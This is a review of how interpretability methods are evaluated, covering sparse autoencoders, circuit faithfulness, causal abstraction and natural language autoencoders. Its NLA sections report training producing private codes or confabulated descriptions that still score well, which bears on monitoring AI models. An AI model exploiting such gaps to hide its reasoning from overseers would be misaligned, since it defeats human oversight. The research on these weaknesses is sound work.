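Heap and colleagues raise this possibility themselves and show how it could work. Suppose the input to a network is x = Dz + noise, where z lists many concepts, only a few of which are present at once, and the columns of D are their directions. Multiplying x by a random matrix W gives WDz plus different noise. This changes the concepts' directions but not the concepts themselves or when they occur, so an SAE could recover the same concepts from the new activations.

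The control supports this account, because its score falls to about chance even though it keeps every trained weight in the layers that do the computing and loses only the fixed link between a token and its vector. Randomising the learned weights while keeping that link barely lowers the score in larger models. The auto-interpretability score evidently depends much more on whether tokens have consistent vectors than on whether the model has learned anything. The chess result is also consistent with this account. Words and many concepts are rare in ordinary text, so a sparse code suits them, but Heap and colleagues point out that a useful chess idea, such as a knight attacking two pieces at once, need not be rare.

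The account is less complete for FVE. In a toy experiment, Heap and colleagues passed structureless random vectors through a small random network and trained SAEs on the output. The SAEs could rebuild this output from a few features almost as well as the output for structured data. Some of the sparse structure in a random network may therefore come from its architecture rather than the text.

If the reply is right, the score accurately measures how well the label describes the feature, and researchers go wrong in what they infer from it. A reader can infer from a label such as "papers" that the model's activations contain the current word, but could have assumed that of almost any language model. The label gives no information about what this model learned. Someone who wants to know whether a model represents deception, for example, needs evidence that the feature would be missing from a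 random model that reads the same text, and a high average score over 100 features doesn't provide that evidence.

Heap and colleagues note that their results don't rule out SAEs on trained models finding more than SAEs on random ones. They recommend routinely reporting scores for random models as a baseline.

### Freezing parts of the autoencoder

Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, kept the language model intact and randomised the SAE. An SAE has an encoder, which decides how active each feature is, and a decoder, which holds one direction for each feature and adds up the directions of the active ones. They compared fully trained SAEs with three restricted kinds:

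- Frozen Decoder: the feature directions are random and never change, and only the encoder learns.
- Frozen Encoder: the encoder's weights are random and never change, and only the decoder and the activation thresholds learn.
- Soft-Frozen Decoder: the directions may move, but each must keep a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with its random starting point. (Cosine similarity is 1 for the same direction and 0 for directions at right angles.)

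The main tests used a middle layer of Gemma 2 2B, a small language model, and SAEs with 73,728 features. The best baselines came close to the fully trained SAEs, scoring 0.87 against 0.90 on interpretability, 0.69 against 0.72 on sparse probing and 0.73 against 0.72 on causal editing. Interpretability is detection accuracy, where guessing scores 0.5. Sparse probing measures how well a single feature can classify text, for example by sentiment or language. Causal editing is the RAVEL test, which measures how well one fact can be changed without disturbing others.

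But the near-matches in interpretability and causal editing come from the Soft-Frozen Decoder, which is only partly random. A direction with a similarity of 0.8 to its starting point can still have a similarity of 0.6 to any chosen direction at right angles to that starting point, whereas two random directions in Gemma's 2,304 dimensions typically have a similarity of about 0.02. The Soft-Frozen Decoder can therefore learn a lot, and its encoder is trained without constraint. Its results show that good scores don't require feature directions to move far from where they started, but they don't show that random directions are as good as learned ones.

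The stricter baselines did worse on most tests. With one SAE design, FVE was 0.85 for the fully trained SAE, 0.79 for the Soft-Frozen Decoder, 0.58 for the Frozen Decoder and 0.60 for the Frozen Encoder. On causal editing, the Frozen Decoder scored 0.57 to 0.62 and the Frozen Encoder about 0.63, compared with 0.72 to 0.74 for full training. Only about 30% of the Frozen Encoder's features had an interpretability score above 0.7. These tests detect a difference between learned and random parts, although the random versions score higher than most people would probably expect.

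Sparse probing is the exception. At one setting, the Frozen Decoder and the fully trained SAE both scored 0.70, and the Frozen Encoder scored 0.65. Korznikov and colleagues suggest that the large dictionary explains these scores. The test picks the best feature for each concept, and among tens of thousands of features, some will match a concept by chance.

### Rebuilding activations without finding the features

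Korznikov and colleagues also tested SAEs on artificial activations whose true features they knew. They drew 3,200 random directions in a 100-dimensional space and made each activation by adding about 20 of them with varying strengths. They then gave the SAEs the correct number of features, both in total and per activation.

When all the features were equally common, three of four SAE designs reached an FVE of about 0.67 but found almost none of the true directions. One found three out of 3,200, counting a similarity above 0.8 as a match. The fourth design, TopK, which keeps a fixed number of features active on every input, found 99.9%. The directions were therefore recoverable, and the other designs had rebuilt the activations in a different way.

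When some features were much more common than others, as in real models, FVE was about 0.71 for all four SAE designs. But TopK recovered 43% of the features, while the others recovered 7% to 9%, nearly all of them among the most common.

Unlike the features in this experiment, real features are probably not independent of one another, and nobody knows whether a real model has a single correct list of features to find. Korznikov and colleagues present both experiments as criticism of the evaluation methods rather than of SAEs in general. They suggest that a new SAE design should have to beat the frozen baselines by a substantial margin.

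### How reliable the SAEBench scores are

Small gaps between SAEs may also be due to chance. *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?* (Chanin, 2026) examined six of the evaluations in *SAEBench*, first by running each one five times on the same SAE with different random seeds. Any difference between these runs is noise. If their scores have a standard deviation of s, two single runs have to differ by about 3.93 × s before the difference is reliable at the 95% level.

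| Score | Average | Standard deviation | Smallest reliable difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sparse probing, 113 datasets, one feature | 0.763 | 0.001 | 0.004 |
| RAVEL causal editing (disentanglement) | 0.706 | 0.001 | 0.004 |
| Auto-interpretability | 0.839 | 0.004 | 0.016 |
| Sparse probing, 5 datasets, one feature | 0.722 | 0.009 | 0.035 |
| Spurious correlation removal, 10 features | 0.174 | 0.008 | 0.031 |
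| Targeted probe perturbation, 50 features | 0.094 | 0.021 | 0.083 |

By this standard, the 0.03 gap that Korznikov and colleagues found on sparse probing could be noise if it came from single runs, because they used the version with few datasets. The 0.03 gap on interpretability is probably real, although their test passages differed from SAEBench's.

The metrics in the last two rows of the table use probes, which are simple classifiers trained on a model's activations. For spurious correlation removal (SCR), researchers train a probe on biased data, such as a set where all the doctors are men. They then switch off the SAE features most closely tied to gender and measure how much of the probe's bias disappears. For targeted probe perturbation (TPP), they switch off the features that matter most to one probe and check whether its accuracy falls more than that of the other probes.

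As a second check, Chanin scored SAEs repeatedly during training. With 500 features switched off, both SCR and TPP fell as training went on, so a barely trained SAE scored higher than a finished one. At its standard setting of ten features, SCR also fell for two of four SAEs. On artificial data with known features, SCR was negatively correlated with the SAEs' true quality when many features were switched off. Chanin advises against using either score.

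The other scores often failed to separate similar SAEs. Chanin trained four variants of one design, each from three random starting points, and tested whether the choice of variant affected each score more than chance would explain. The effect was clear for only seven of 34 metrics. Four of these measure how well the SAE reconstructs activations, two are versions of sparse probing with 113 datasets, and one is RAVEL's disentanglement score. On several other metrics, each of the three starting points produced a different winner. The metrics' rankings had an average correlation of 0.44 when the SAEs were very different, but only 0.08 for the similar variants.

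Chanin points out that a reliable score can still measure the wrong thing. RAVEL's disentanglement score hardly varied between runs and could separate similar SAEs, yet the Soft-Frozen Decoder matched full training on it. Reconstruction was the steadiest measure, but SAEs that had missed over 90% of the true features looked as good as TopK on it. Auto-interpretability is also repeatable, but Chanin couldn't check it against known features, because artificial features have no meaning for a label to describe.

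*Calibrated concept profiles* (2026) requires a method of reading a model's neurons with a fixed set of prompts to pass two null tests before anyone interprets its output. It also sets seven checks that measure how much the results depend on things like the length or number of the prompts, and researchers report these as restrictions. A researcher who changes the model or the prompts has to run all nine again.

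## Circuits and algorithms that would fit any network

Heatmaps and feature labels describe single inputs or single units. Researchers also try to explain how a network carries out a whole task, by finding the circuit responsible or naming the algorithm the network runs. A circuit can get a perfect faithfulness score by including the entire network. A proposed algorithm can get a perfect score on almost any network, even a random one, if the researcher is free to choose how the algorithm corresponds to the network.

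### Measuring a circuit's faithfulness

*Interpretability in the Wild* (Wang, Variengien and colleagues, 2022) describes the GPT-2 circuit mentioned earlier, which completes the sentence about Mary, John and the drink with "Mary". The circuit contains 26 of the 144 attention heads in the smallest GPT-2. Some heads detect that "John" occurs twice, some steer attention away from the repeated name, and some copy the remaining name to the output.

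To test the circuit, the researchers disabled, or ablated, all the other heads by replacing each head's output with its average over similar sentences containing three unrelated names. This average keeps information about the grammar but not about which name is repeated. Setting the outputs to zero would be cruder, because later parts of the network may rely on each head's usual average output.

The measure of performance was the logit difference, the network's raw score for "Mary" minus its raw score for "John". It averaged 3.56 for the full network and 3.10 for the circuit, so the circuit's faithfulness was 87%.

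If the circuit is the whole network, there is nothing to ablate and faithfulness is 100%. Wang and colleagues' next criterion, completeness, requires the circuit and the network to keep matching when the same heads are removed from both. This exposes circuits that lack backup heads. In GPT-2, for example, disabling all three main name-copying heads lowers the logit difference by only 5%, because other heads take over. But the whole network also passes this test, since it matches itself whichever heads are removed. Miller, Chughtai and Saunders (2024), in *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust*, call the whole network "trivially optimal" on both criteria.

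The whole network should fail the third criterion, minimality. For each head in the circuit, the researcher has to find some set of other heads such that disabling the head noticeably changes the logit difference when that set is already disabled. A head that has nothing to do with names would fail this test. All the heads in Wang and colleagues' circuit passed, although some changed the logit difference by only about 1% of its original value.

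Faithfulness was also a poor guide to which of two small circuits was better. The published circuit's logit difference was within 0.46 of the full network's, but a simpler circuit that left out the backup heads and two heads that push against the right answer came within 0.1. Removing random sets of heads showed that the simpler circuit was less complete. But when Wang and colleagues searched for the most damaging sets to remove, both circuits did badly. The gap between the published circuit and the network reached 3.09, nearly the whole original logit difference.

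### Scoring circuits of every size

Mueller, Geiger and colleagues (2025), in *MIB*, a benchmark for mechanistic interpretability, build size into the score. If m is the logit difference, the faithfulness of a circuit C in a network N is

f = (m(C) − m(nothing)) / (m(N) − m(nothing)),

where "nothing" is the network with every part ablated. The whole network gets 1 by definition. The benchmark therefore grades a method on the circuits it finds at ten sizes, from 0.1% to 100% of the network's connections, and plots f against size. The circuit-model distance (CMD) is the area between this curve and the line f = 1, so 0 is best.

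If a method's circuits recover nothing until they include every connection, its CMD is about 0.75. That is 0.5 for the sizes up to 50%, plus 0.25 for the straight line drawn between the last two sizes, 50% and 100%. Random circuits scored between 0.68 and 0.75 in the benchmark's tests, while the best methods scored 0.03 or less on sentences like the one about Mary. The whole network no longer gets much credit, because it counts at only one of the ten sizes.

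The benchmark also reports the area under the curve, called CPR, where higher is better. Leaving out heads that push towards the wrong answer can raise f above 1. This improves the CPR score, even though the circuit then does the task better than the network it is supposed to explain. CMD penalises deviations from 1 in either direction.

A good CMD doesn't guarantee that a method has found the right connections. Mueller and colleagues trained one network to use a known circuit. The method with the best CMD overall separated that circuit's connections from the rest with an AUC of 0.71. A much weaker method, whose CMD was worse than random in three of eleven comparisons, also got 0.71. This result comes from a single network, but no other network in the benchmark has a known correct circuit to check against.

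CMD has the same drawback as the size penalties for heatmaps. If a network really does spread a task over half its connections, an accurate circuit will score badly. The best CMD on hard science questions was 0.18, compared with almost 0 on arithmetic, but we can't tell from the score alone whether the methods did worse or the computation was more spread out. Mueller and colleagues recommend their treatment of size mainly for comparing methods, not as an absolute measure.

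### How far the score moves with the ablation

Miller and colleagues re-tested the GPT-2 circuit with small changes to the procedure:

- Ablating individual connections between heads, instead of whole heads, raised the score substantially.
- Replacing outputs with those from a single other sentence, instead of an average, tended to lower it.
- Ablating at every word position, instead of exempting the positions where each head is supposed to act, lowered it too.

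The same circuit scored anywhere from below 0% to above 100%, depending on the combination. The version that best matches Wang and colleagues' description, with specific connections and positions, had a median score well above 100%.

The average also hides large differences between sentences. A circuit that recovered 200% of the logit difference on half the sentences and 0% on the rest would average a perfect 100%. The real circuit's scores for individual sentences varied widely, with a few outliers in the tens of thousands of percent. Such outliers are possible because the percentage becomes very large when the full network's logit difference is close to zero.

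Miller and colleagues argue that there is often no single correct ablation, and they show why with a tiny transformer whose weights were compiled from a known program. The program computes what share of the characters so far are "x". One connection in the transformer carries only information about each character's position. Setting its value to zero destroys that information, so the circuit has to include the connection. But replacing the value with the one from another input changes nothing, because positions are the same in every input, so the circuit can leave the connection out. Whether it belongs in the circuit depends on whether working out the position counts as part of the task.

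Mueller and colleagues deal with this by pairing every test input with a fixed counterpart, which supplies the replacement values. Everyone's circuits are then tested the same way, but the benchmark's designers have decided what the task is.

### Swapping the variables of an algorithm

A circuit identifies where a network does something, but a reader usually also wants to know what the network computes there. Causal abstraction is a way to test hypotheses about this. The researcher proposes an algorithm with named variables, changes one of them, makes the matching change inside the network, and checks whether the algorithm and the network still give the same answer.

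Mueller and colleagues illustrate this with the rule of carrying the one. For 17 + 25, the carry is 1 and the answer is 42. For 30 + 47, the carry is 0. If the algorithm works on 17 + 25 but takes its carry from 30 + 47, it answers 32. The researcher then runs the network on 30 + 47, copies the part of the activation that supposedly holds the carry, and pastes it into a run on 17 + 25. The swap succeeds if the network also answers 32. Interchange intervention accuracy (IIA) is the share of such swaps that succeed.

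The carry probably isn't stored in a few individual units, so researchers use an alignment map, an invertible function that rewrites the activation as a new list of numbers. They swap some of those numbers and apply the inverse to get an activation back. The map is usually a rotation, which is linear, and they train it to make as many swaps as possible succeed.

Rotations, which are linear maps, can fail this test. Even in the best layer, the carry variable's interchange intervention accuracy (IIA) was only 35% in Gemma 2 2B and 65% in Llama 3.1 8B. But the definition of causal abstraction doesn't require the map to be linear.

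### Why an unrestricted map always succeeds

Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, prove that, without a restriction on the map, every algorithm that solves a task is a perfect match for every network that solves it. The theorem has five assumptions:

1. The possible inputs can be listed one by one, as texts and digital images can.
2. Different inputs produce different activations in every layer.
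3. In every layer, some activation leads to each possible output.
4. The network is big enough to give each of the algorithm's variables its own place, in the right order, with room to spare in each layer.
5. The network solves the task.

These are fairly mild. Sutter and colleagues prove that the second almost always holds for a transformer with random weights, if we ignore rounding.

The map can do this because every input has its own activation, so every number on the new list can encode the exact input. After the swap in the sums example, one number encodes 30 + 47 and the others encode 17 + 25. No ordinary input produces this mixture, so the network's normal behaviour doesn't determine which activation it should map to. The inverse map can therefore send it to any unused activation from which the remaining layers output 32. There are always enough of these, because activations vary continuously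 while the inputs can be listed.

Such a map is a large lookup table that already contains the algorithm's answers. The network performs only the last step, turning a chosen activation into an output. A different table would make the same network match an algorithm that never carries.

### Random networks and rival algorithms

The theorem proves only that such a map exists, so Sutter and colleagues tested whether one could be trained. They used invertible neural networks of adjustable size as the non-linear maps. On a small network with random weights, the largest maps reached an IIA of over 80% for the task of deciding whether, given two pairs of vectors, the vectors match in both pairs or in neither.

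Another experiment tested Pythia language models on the task of choosing between two names. The algorithm has one variable, which records whether the names occur in the order ABAB or ABBA. Randomly initialised models of all four sizes reached an IIA of 100%. The two smallest models do not learn the task even with full training, but the maps could still align the algorithm with them.

These networks violate the theorem's fifth assumption, so the theorem doesn't apply to them. They probably score well because IIA counts only runs that include a swap. The map can rewrite the activation in each of those runs, so the score doesn't reflect the network's failure to do the task unaided.

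The most troubling experiment for people who want to identify a network's algorithm used networks whose algorithms were already known. The algorithms "(a and b) or (b and c)" and "b and (a or c)" compute the same function of three facts. Sutter and colleagues trained one network to use the first and another to use the second. With linear maps, the right algorithm had an almost perfect IIA in the layer where they had trained it, while the wrong one had about 75% on the first network and 65% on the second. With non-linear maps, the right and wrong algorithms had nearly the same IIA.

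Some attempts failed. On the equality task, accuracy for an algorithm that just copies the first vector stayed at about 50%, or chance. The map could fit this algorithm on 1,000 training examples but not on 1.28 million, probably because the map was too small for the lookup table it needed. With the largest Pythia model, the search also failed for one of five training runs.

### Unseen names, linear maps and simple maps

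A lookup table should fail on inputs it doesn't contain. When Sutter and colleagues trained the map on one set of names and tested it on another, they found no alignment for the random model, while the trained model still reached 100%. This is the best evidence that the test can be fixed.

The value of a held-out test depends on what the researcher holds out. The 100% score for random models also came from unseen sentences, but the names in them had occurred in training. The maps that matched a network to the wrong algorithm also did so on unseen inputs. Testing on new inputs can reveal that a map has memorised its examples, but not that it has learned to compute the algorithm itself instead of finding it in the network.

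The usual defence is to allow only linear maps. In the largest Pythia model, the linear map's IIA rose during training roughly in step with the model's ability to do the task, as one would hope. But the restriction is justified only if the network stores the relevant variable linearly. *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (2025) reports no known case of a pretrained large language model storing such a variable non-linearly, although small recurrent networks do.

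*Parasite Features* (2026) shows that even linear maps can link causally unrelated features so that together they imitate the variable a researcher is looking for. More flexible maps raise the risk, but the paper still recommends trying them when simple ones fail. In the competition described in *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* (2025), which used the *MIB* benchmark, non-linear methods substantially improved the scores for causal variables. The higher scores could mean that these methods found variables that rotations miss, or that the maps were supplying more of the computation.

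A third option is to allow any map but penalize complexity. An eight-layer map matched the largest Pythia model almost perfectly at every stage of training, including before the model had learned anything. Maps of one or two layers matched it only later in training. The simplest map that works therefore reveals something about the network, even when the score of the most complex map doesn't. Sutter and colleagues couldn't find a principled way to weigh complexity against accuracy. Researchers had the same argument about probes years earlier and never settled it.

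### Explanations that shorten a proof

*Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability* (Gross, Agrawal and colleagues, 2024) offers one way to judge an explanation, which is to use it to prove a lower bound on the network's accuracy. The explanation gets credit if it makes the proof shorter or the bound tighter.

"Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability" studies 151 tiny transformers, each with one layer and one attention head, trained to output the largest of four numbers between 0 and 63. Its explanation is that the head attends about 3.4 times as strongly to each number as to the number just below it, and then copies whatever it attends to. An ordinary ablation replaces the parts the explanation doesn't cover with typical values, whereas a proof has to assume they take whichever values would hurt accuracy most.

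| Proof | Approximate number of operations | Guaranteed accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Null proof | almost none | 0% |
| Run the network on every input | 2⁴⁷ | 99.9% |
| Split the network into three paths and check each exhaustively | 2²⁵ | 95.3% |
| Also use the explanation of how the paths work | 2²¹ | 70.2% |

With an empty explanation, a proof has to assume the worst case throughout, so it guarantees nothing. Using the whole network as its own explanation gives the tightest guarantee, but the proof still has to run every input. A lookup-table map should fail too, because a proof that relied on it would have to check the table's entries. Splitting the network into paths makes the proof about four million times shorter and lowers the guaranteed accuracy by less than five percentage points, so that understanding is clearly useful. The last step makes the proof another 16 times shorter but lowers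 the guaranteed accuracy by 25 points, partly because the explanation doesn't match the network exactly.

*Evaluating Explanations* (2025) recommends using compact proofs to test accuracy and simplicity together in mechanistic explanations found by any method. So far, these proofs scale poorly. Trained networks contain small irregularities that look like noise. They do little harm in practice, but a proof has to cover the case where they combine in the worst possible way, and that worst case grows with every component they pass through. Even in these one-layer networks, some of the short proofs guaranteed only about three correct answers in a million. Gross and colleagues identify this compounding as a key obstacle, and it can build up further in large language models because they have many more layers.

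A proof also needs a formal definition of good performance. "Outputs the largest number" is easy to write down, but nobody has a comparable definition for most of what people want to know about a language model, such as whether it is being honest.

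## Descriptions of activations that give back the text

Finding a circuit or testing an algorithm takes a lot of work for every new task. An activation verbalizer avoids much of that work by describing a model's activations in plain English. But the activations come from a text that researchers can usually read themselves, so a description that only restates the text is as vacuous as an explanation that copies the whole input.

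### Benchmarks that the text alone can solve

*Do Activation Verbalization Methods Convey Privileged Information?* (Li, Ceballos Arroyo and colleagues, 2026) tested two ways of describing activations. Both insert activations from a target model into a second language model, the verbalizer, which answers a question about them. Patchscopes inserts the activation of a single token and needs no extra training. Latent Interpretation Tuning (LIT) inserts the activations of every token and trains the verbalizer to answer such questions.

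The questions came from a benchmark that earlier researchers had used for these methods. For example, the target model reads a text that mentions the United States, and the verbalizer has to name the country's currency from the activations. As a baseline, Li and colleagues gave the same language model the original text and the question, but no activations. The table shows the share of correct answers, averaged over six kinds of question.

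| Method | Input | Llama 3.1 8B | Ministral 8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patchscopes | one activation | 0.38 | 0.27 |
| LIT | all activations | 0.64 | 0.61 |
| Baseline | text only | 0.64 | 0.68 |

With Llama, LIT scored higher than the baseline at identifying which sport an athlete plays (0.84 against 0.76) but lower at identifying which country a food comes from (0.45 against 0.58).

The baseline does well because the model has already learned that the United States uses the dollar, so it only needs to identify the country the text mentions, and the activations contain enough of the text for that. Li and colleagues trained a model to rebuild the text from one layer's activations, then gave the rebuilt text to an ordinary copy of Llama, which also averaged 0.64. LIT's score on this benchmark therefore gives no reason to think that it does more than recover the text, though this doesn't prove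 that LIT works that way.

A better test uses facts that the target model has learned and the verbalizer hasn't. Li and colleagues trained target models on biographies of invented people. When their countries, foods and sports were made up too, both methods had zero accuracy. When these details were realistic and fitted the names, LIT named the right country 72% of the time. That fell to 3% after the researchers shuffled the details among the people, which suggests that the verbalizer had been predicting the country from the name.

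They also tried the reverse, with a verbalizer that had learned the made-up facts and a target model that hadn't. A faithful verbalizer should have got nothing right, but LIT's accuracy was between 12% and 45%, depending on the question. Luck probably explains some of this, since each question had at most ten possible answers. The result is still a serious problem for anyone who wants to find out what the target model has learned.

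### How a natural language autoencoder works

Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, introduced a method that doesn't need questions with known answers. Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, already uses it in audits of new models. A natural language autoencoder (NLA) consists of two language models, both made from copies of the target model:

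- The verbalizer gets a fixed prompt in which one activation stands in for a word, and it writes a few short paragraphs about that activation.
- The reconstructor gets only those paragraphs and tries to rebuild the activation. It keeps the target model's layers up to the one that the activation came from, plus a learned linear step that turns its own final activation into a guess.

Training has two stages:

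1. In the warm start, Claude reads pieces of text that break off at random points, and lists what a language model would probably use to predict the next words. The verbalizer learns to write these lists from the activations, and the reconstructor learns to do the reverse. At this point FVE is typically 0.3 to 0.4.
2. In reinforcement learning, the verbalizer writes a description z of an activation h, and the reconstructor turns it into a guess ĥ(z). The verbalizer's reward is essentially −‖h − ĥ(z)‖², the negative squared error, so it learns to write whatever helps the reconstructor most. The reconstructor trains on the same descriptions, and a penalty keeps the verbalizer close to its warm-start style.

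The finished NLAs had an FVE between 0.6 and 0.8. For example, if always predicting the average activation gave a squared error of 0.5 and the NLA's predictions gave 0.15, FVE would be 1 − 0.15/0.5 = 0.7.

### Quoting the text

This objective doesn't require descriptions to be true, or even readable. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues name two ways training could go wrong. The first is that the two models could develop a private code. In some early runs without a warm start, the descriptions turned into garbled text while FVE rose. The second is that the verbalizer could copy out the text that produced the activation. Copying should work very well, because the reconstructor starts with the same layers as the target model and could largely repeat the original computation.

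Their NLAs sometimes quote whole sentences, but they can't always copy the whole text, because descriptions are limited to under 500 tokens and the training texts can be longer. A short quotation may be enough to score well, though. Bazzani and Mossing (2026), in *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders*, trained a reconstructor that received only the last 12 tokens of the text and no description. It reached an FVE of 0.64 on new documents, compared with about 0.8 for the NLA they were studying. Anyone who has the text learns nothing from those 12 tokens, so they are in effect a null explanation, and an FVE of 0.8 for this model should be compared with 0.64 rather than 0.

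The NLA in that comparison was a variant that reads activations from 12 neighbouring positions at once. Its descriptions repeated 11.2 consecutive tokens of the text on average, compared with 2.8 for the standard NLA. Bazzani and Mossing don't consider this a major problem so far, because the variant did about as well on most of their other tests.

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues tested whether the descriptions contained a private code by paraphrasing them, shuffling their paragraphs and translating them into French. FVE fell only slightly, so the reconstructor seems to rely mostly on the ordinary meaning of the words. This is good evidence against a code but not against repetition of the text, because a paraphrased quotation still conveys what the text was about.

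Most of their other tests don't address repetition either. In five evaluations, a judge answered questions using the descriptions, and scores improved during training, though sometimes only a little. On one classification test, the NLA for Claude Opus 4.6 went from 83% to 86%. They acknowledge that a language model given the full input would probably score high on all five, and they use the evaluations only to compare NLAs with one another. That is reasonable, but a rising score may show only that the descriptions contain more of the text.

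### Which words earn the score

An NLA can also reconstruct activations well while getting almost everything about the text wrong. *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders* (Denamganaï, 2026) cites an experiment on Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model, in which researchers warm-started an NLA on false statements that Claude wrote about each text. After reinforcement learning, its FVE was 0.68, compared with 0.70 for a normal NLA. Claude judged only 0.7% of its claims plausible, meaning true of the text. The figure for the normal NLA was also low, at 7.6%, and had fallen from 21% during reinforcement learning.

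Claude nearly always quoted the end of the text correctly, even while inventing everything else. For an advertisement about Latin American textile art that broke off at the word "wheat", it made up an origin in Portuguese fishing villages but named "wheat" as the last word. The same researchers trained another NLA using only the paragraph about the last token, and its FVE was 0.67.

Most of the score seems to come from the words that repeat the end of the text. This makes sense because an activation belongs to one position in the text, and the word at that position probably affects it more than most others do. The paragraphs about the text's genre, topic and direction, which a reader would find most interesting, add very little to the score.

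Another possible explanation for the false descriptions' high FVE is that the reconstructor learned to work back from typical falsehoods to the truth, since Claude's inventions stayed close to the text's theme. Either way, a high FVE doesn't show that the claims are true. The experiment used a small model and only 20,000 documents, and NLAs for larger models may make fewer false claims.

Training for reconstruction does remove some kinds of padding. When every warm-start description ended with a sentence calling for the destruction of Carthage, the NLA dropped the sentence within 100 training steps. A sentence that is the same for every activation takes up limited space without helping the reconstructor. A vacuous description that changes with the text, such as a quotation, can help it.

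Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found a weak link between a claim's truth and its effect on the score. They deleted single claims from descriptions and measured how much worse the reconstruction became. Deleting true claims worsened the reconstruction more than deleting false ones, and deleting false claims related to the text worsened it more than deleting unrelated false claims. But the results were too noisy to determine whether any particular claim was true.

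### Better reconstruction and more invented details

If true claims help reconstruction more than false ones, training should reduce the rate of false claims. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that the rate stayed roughly flat. In *Understanding Confabulation and Rethinking Reconstruction in Activation Explanations*, Lek, Xia and colleagues (2026) trained NLAs on three open models and found that the rate rose.

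They used a language model to judge separately what a reader can work out from a description, whether the text supports its claims, and how well it is written. An index that combines unsupported claims with writing defects rose with FVE, with correlations of 0.78, 0.90 and 0.96. Many things change together during training, so this doesn't prove that better reconstruction causes invented claims. But in four NLAs that Anthropic had released, 76% to 93% of the checkable claims were unsupported or contradicted.

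One text gave Jonn Hart's real name as Di'Jonn Grizzell and said that "Jonn Hart" is a stage name. The NLA's description correctly indicated that someone's real name was coming up, but gave it as Kristopher Ellis, Scott Gellell and Tracy Ellzell. A reader who had only the description would understand the gist but get every detail wrong.

The descriptions were still informative. From the released NLAs' descriptions alone, the judge could pick the text's true continuation out of ten at least 96% of the time. A rough idea of the topic might be enough for that, so Lek and colleagues also used hard negatives, which are pairs of similar texts that give different answers to the same question. Suppose one text reads "Alice lent Bob a book" and the other "Bob lent Alice a book", and the question is who lent the book. The score is

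log [p(correct answer | description of this text) / p(correct answer | description of the other text)].

A description that mentions only that someone lent a book scores 0. The average score was between 0.6 and 1.1 after the warm start and rose to between 1.2 and 2.4 within a few hundred training steps. Without a description, the judge gave the correct answer a probability of 0.5. Later in training, the right description typically raised this to between 0.68 and 0.82, and the description of the other text lowered it to between 0.08 and 0.20.

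This shows that the descriptions contain details specific to one text, but not that they contain anything a reader of that text wouldn't already know, because a description that quoted the sentence about Alice would do extremely well.

### Information that the squared error ignores

Lek and colleagues also prove that some true information has no effect on the standard reward. A description usually fits many possible activations. Let μ be their average. All activations have length 1, so if u is a guess of length 1, its squared error for an activation h is 2 − 2(h · u). The average error over these activations is 2 − 2(μ · u). The best guess points in the direction of μ and has an average error of 2 − 2‖μ‖. The best score therefore depends only on μ, not on how the activations spread around it.

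Suppose an activation is equally likely to point left, right, up or down. The description "horizontal" rules out up and down. Left and right average to zero, so the best possible error is 2. Without a description, the four directions also average to zero and the best possible error is still 2, so the description gets no credit for halving the possibilities.

Their alternative, Flow-NLA, gives the reconstructor the description and a noisy copy of the activation, and trains it to remove the noise. If the noisy copy lies between right and up, the reconstructor can use the word "horizontal" to choose right, so the word now earns a reward. The full reward adds up the errors over many levels of noise.

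| Target model | Unsupported claims, standard NLA | Unsupported claims, Flow-NLA | Classification, standard NLA | Classification, Flow-NLA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 83.7% | 71.9% | 79.7% | 80.3% |
| Gemma 3 12B | 77.8% | 60.8% | 84.2% | 83.8% |
| Apertus 8B | 81.3% | 72.8% | 77.5% | 78.4% |

Flow-NLA's descriptions contain fewer unsupported claims and are about as useful for classifying the texts. But even in its best result, three in five claims are unsupported. The new reward still depends on how well a description predicts the activation, so it doesn't discourage quotation either. Lek and colleagues caution that they can't attribute the improvement to the new reward alone, because the runs differed in other ways.

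### Rewarding true claims makes descriptions vague

Bazzani and Mossing tried to reduce false claims by penalising them when training NLAs for Qwen3-8B. Claude Opus 4.8 judged each description against the text, and its score became part of the verbalizer's reward. When they applied this reward throughout training, false claims became rarer, but apparently because the descriptions became vaguer and more hedged.

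One example is a text about an event run by a university's Korean Language Program, with Cornell gift cards as the prize. The normal NLA described a student organisation at UC Berkeley promoting a Korean club at Loyola Chicago. The NLA trained for accuracy described an "academic event or presentation announcement involving Korean language or cultural participation", probably at a university. It described a list of musical genres as a "music listing involving release or artist context". These descriptions are more accurate, but they would fit thousands of other texts.

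Denamganaï explains that this is hard to avoid because if a claim is true, so is every weaker claim that follows from it, and the weakest is something like "the model is processing text". If any true description earns the reward, an uninformative one does too. He measures a claim's informativeness as −log μ, where μ is now the share of all activations for which the claim is true. A claim true of every activation scores 0, and one true of one activation in a thousand scores 6.9.

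Bazzani and Mossing's solution was to train on reconstruction first and add the accuracy reward only for the last 50 steps. Their rubric for the judge gives almost no credit for true but empty statements and subtracts heavily for errors. Accuracy improved substantially, while the judge's vagueness rating rose only from 3.2 to 3.6. The NLA also became less likely to mention concepts that the researchers had added to the activations. The rubric doesn't reward or penalise claims about the model's inner state, since the judge can't check them against the text. An accuracy reward of this kind therefore improves the part of the description that a reader could already check against the text.

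### Identifying a state without explaining it

Šekrst and Geld (2026) argue in *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* that reconstruction tests the wrong thing. They imagine a description saying that a state responds to words like "sorry" and "unfortunately", and that it is the model deciding to soften bad news. The first half identifies the state, and the second describes what the state does. If the first half is enough to rebuild the activation, the second can be missing or false without affecting the score. It could instead say that the model is estimating the reader's social class, as long as the new words don't move the reconstruction further from the target.

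Their other example comes from earlier research on Claude 3.5 Haiku, which was asked for the capital of the state containing Dallas. The researchers found a feature for Texas that became active before the model answered "Austin". When they replaced it with a feature for California, the model answered "Sacramento". The Texas activation could be described as "the state where Dallas is" or "the Lone Star State". Both phrases identify Texas, but only the first shows how the model got there. Šekrst and Geld admit that a real reconstructor wouldn't treat the two phrases identically, but they argue that if it did, both would get the same score even though the first explains more.

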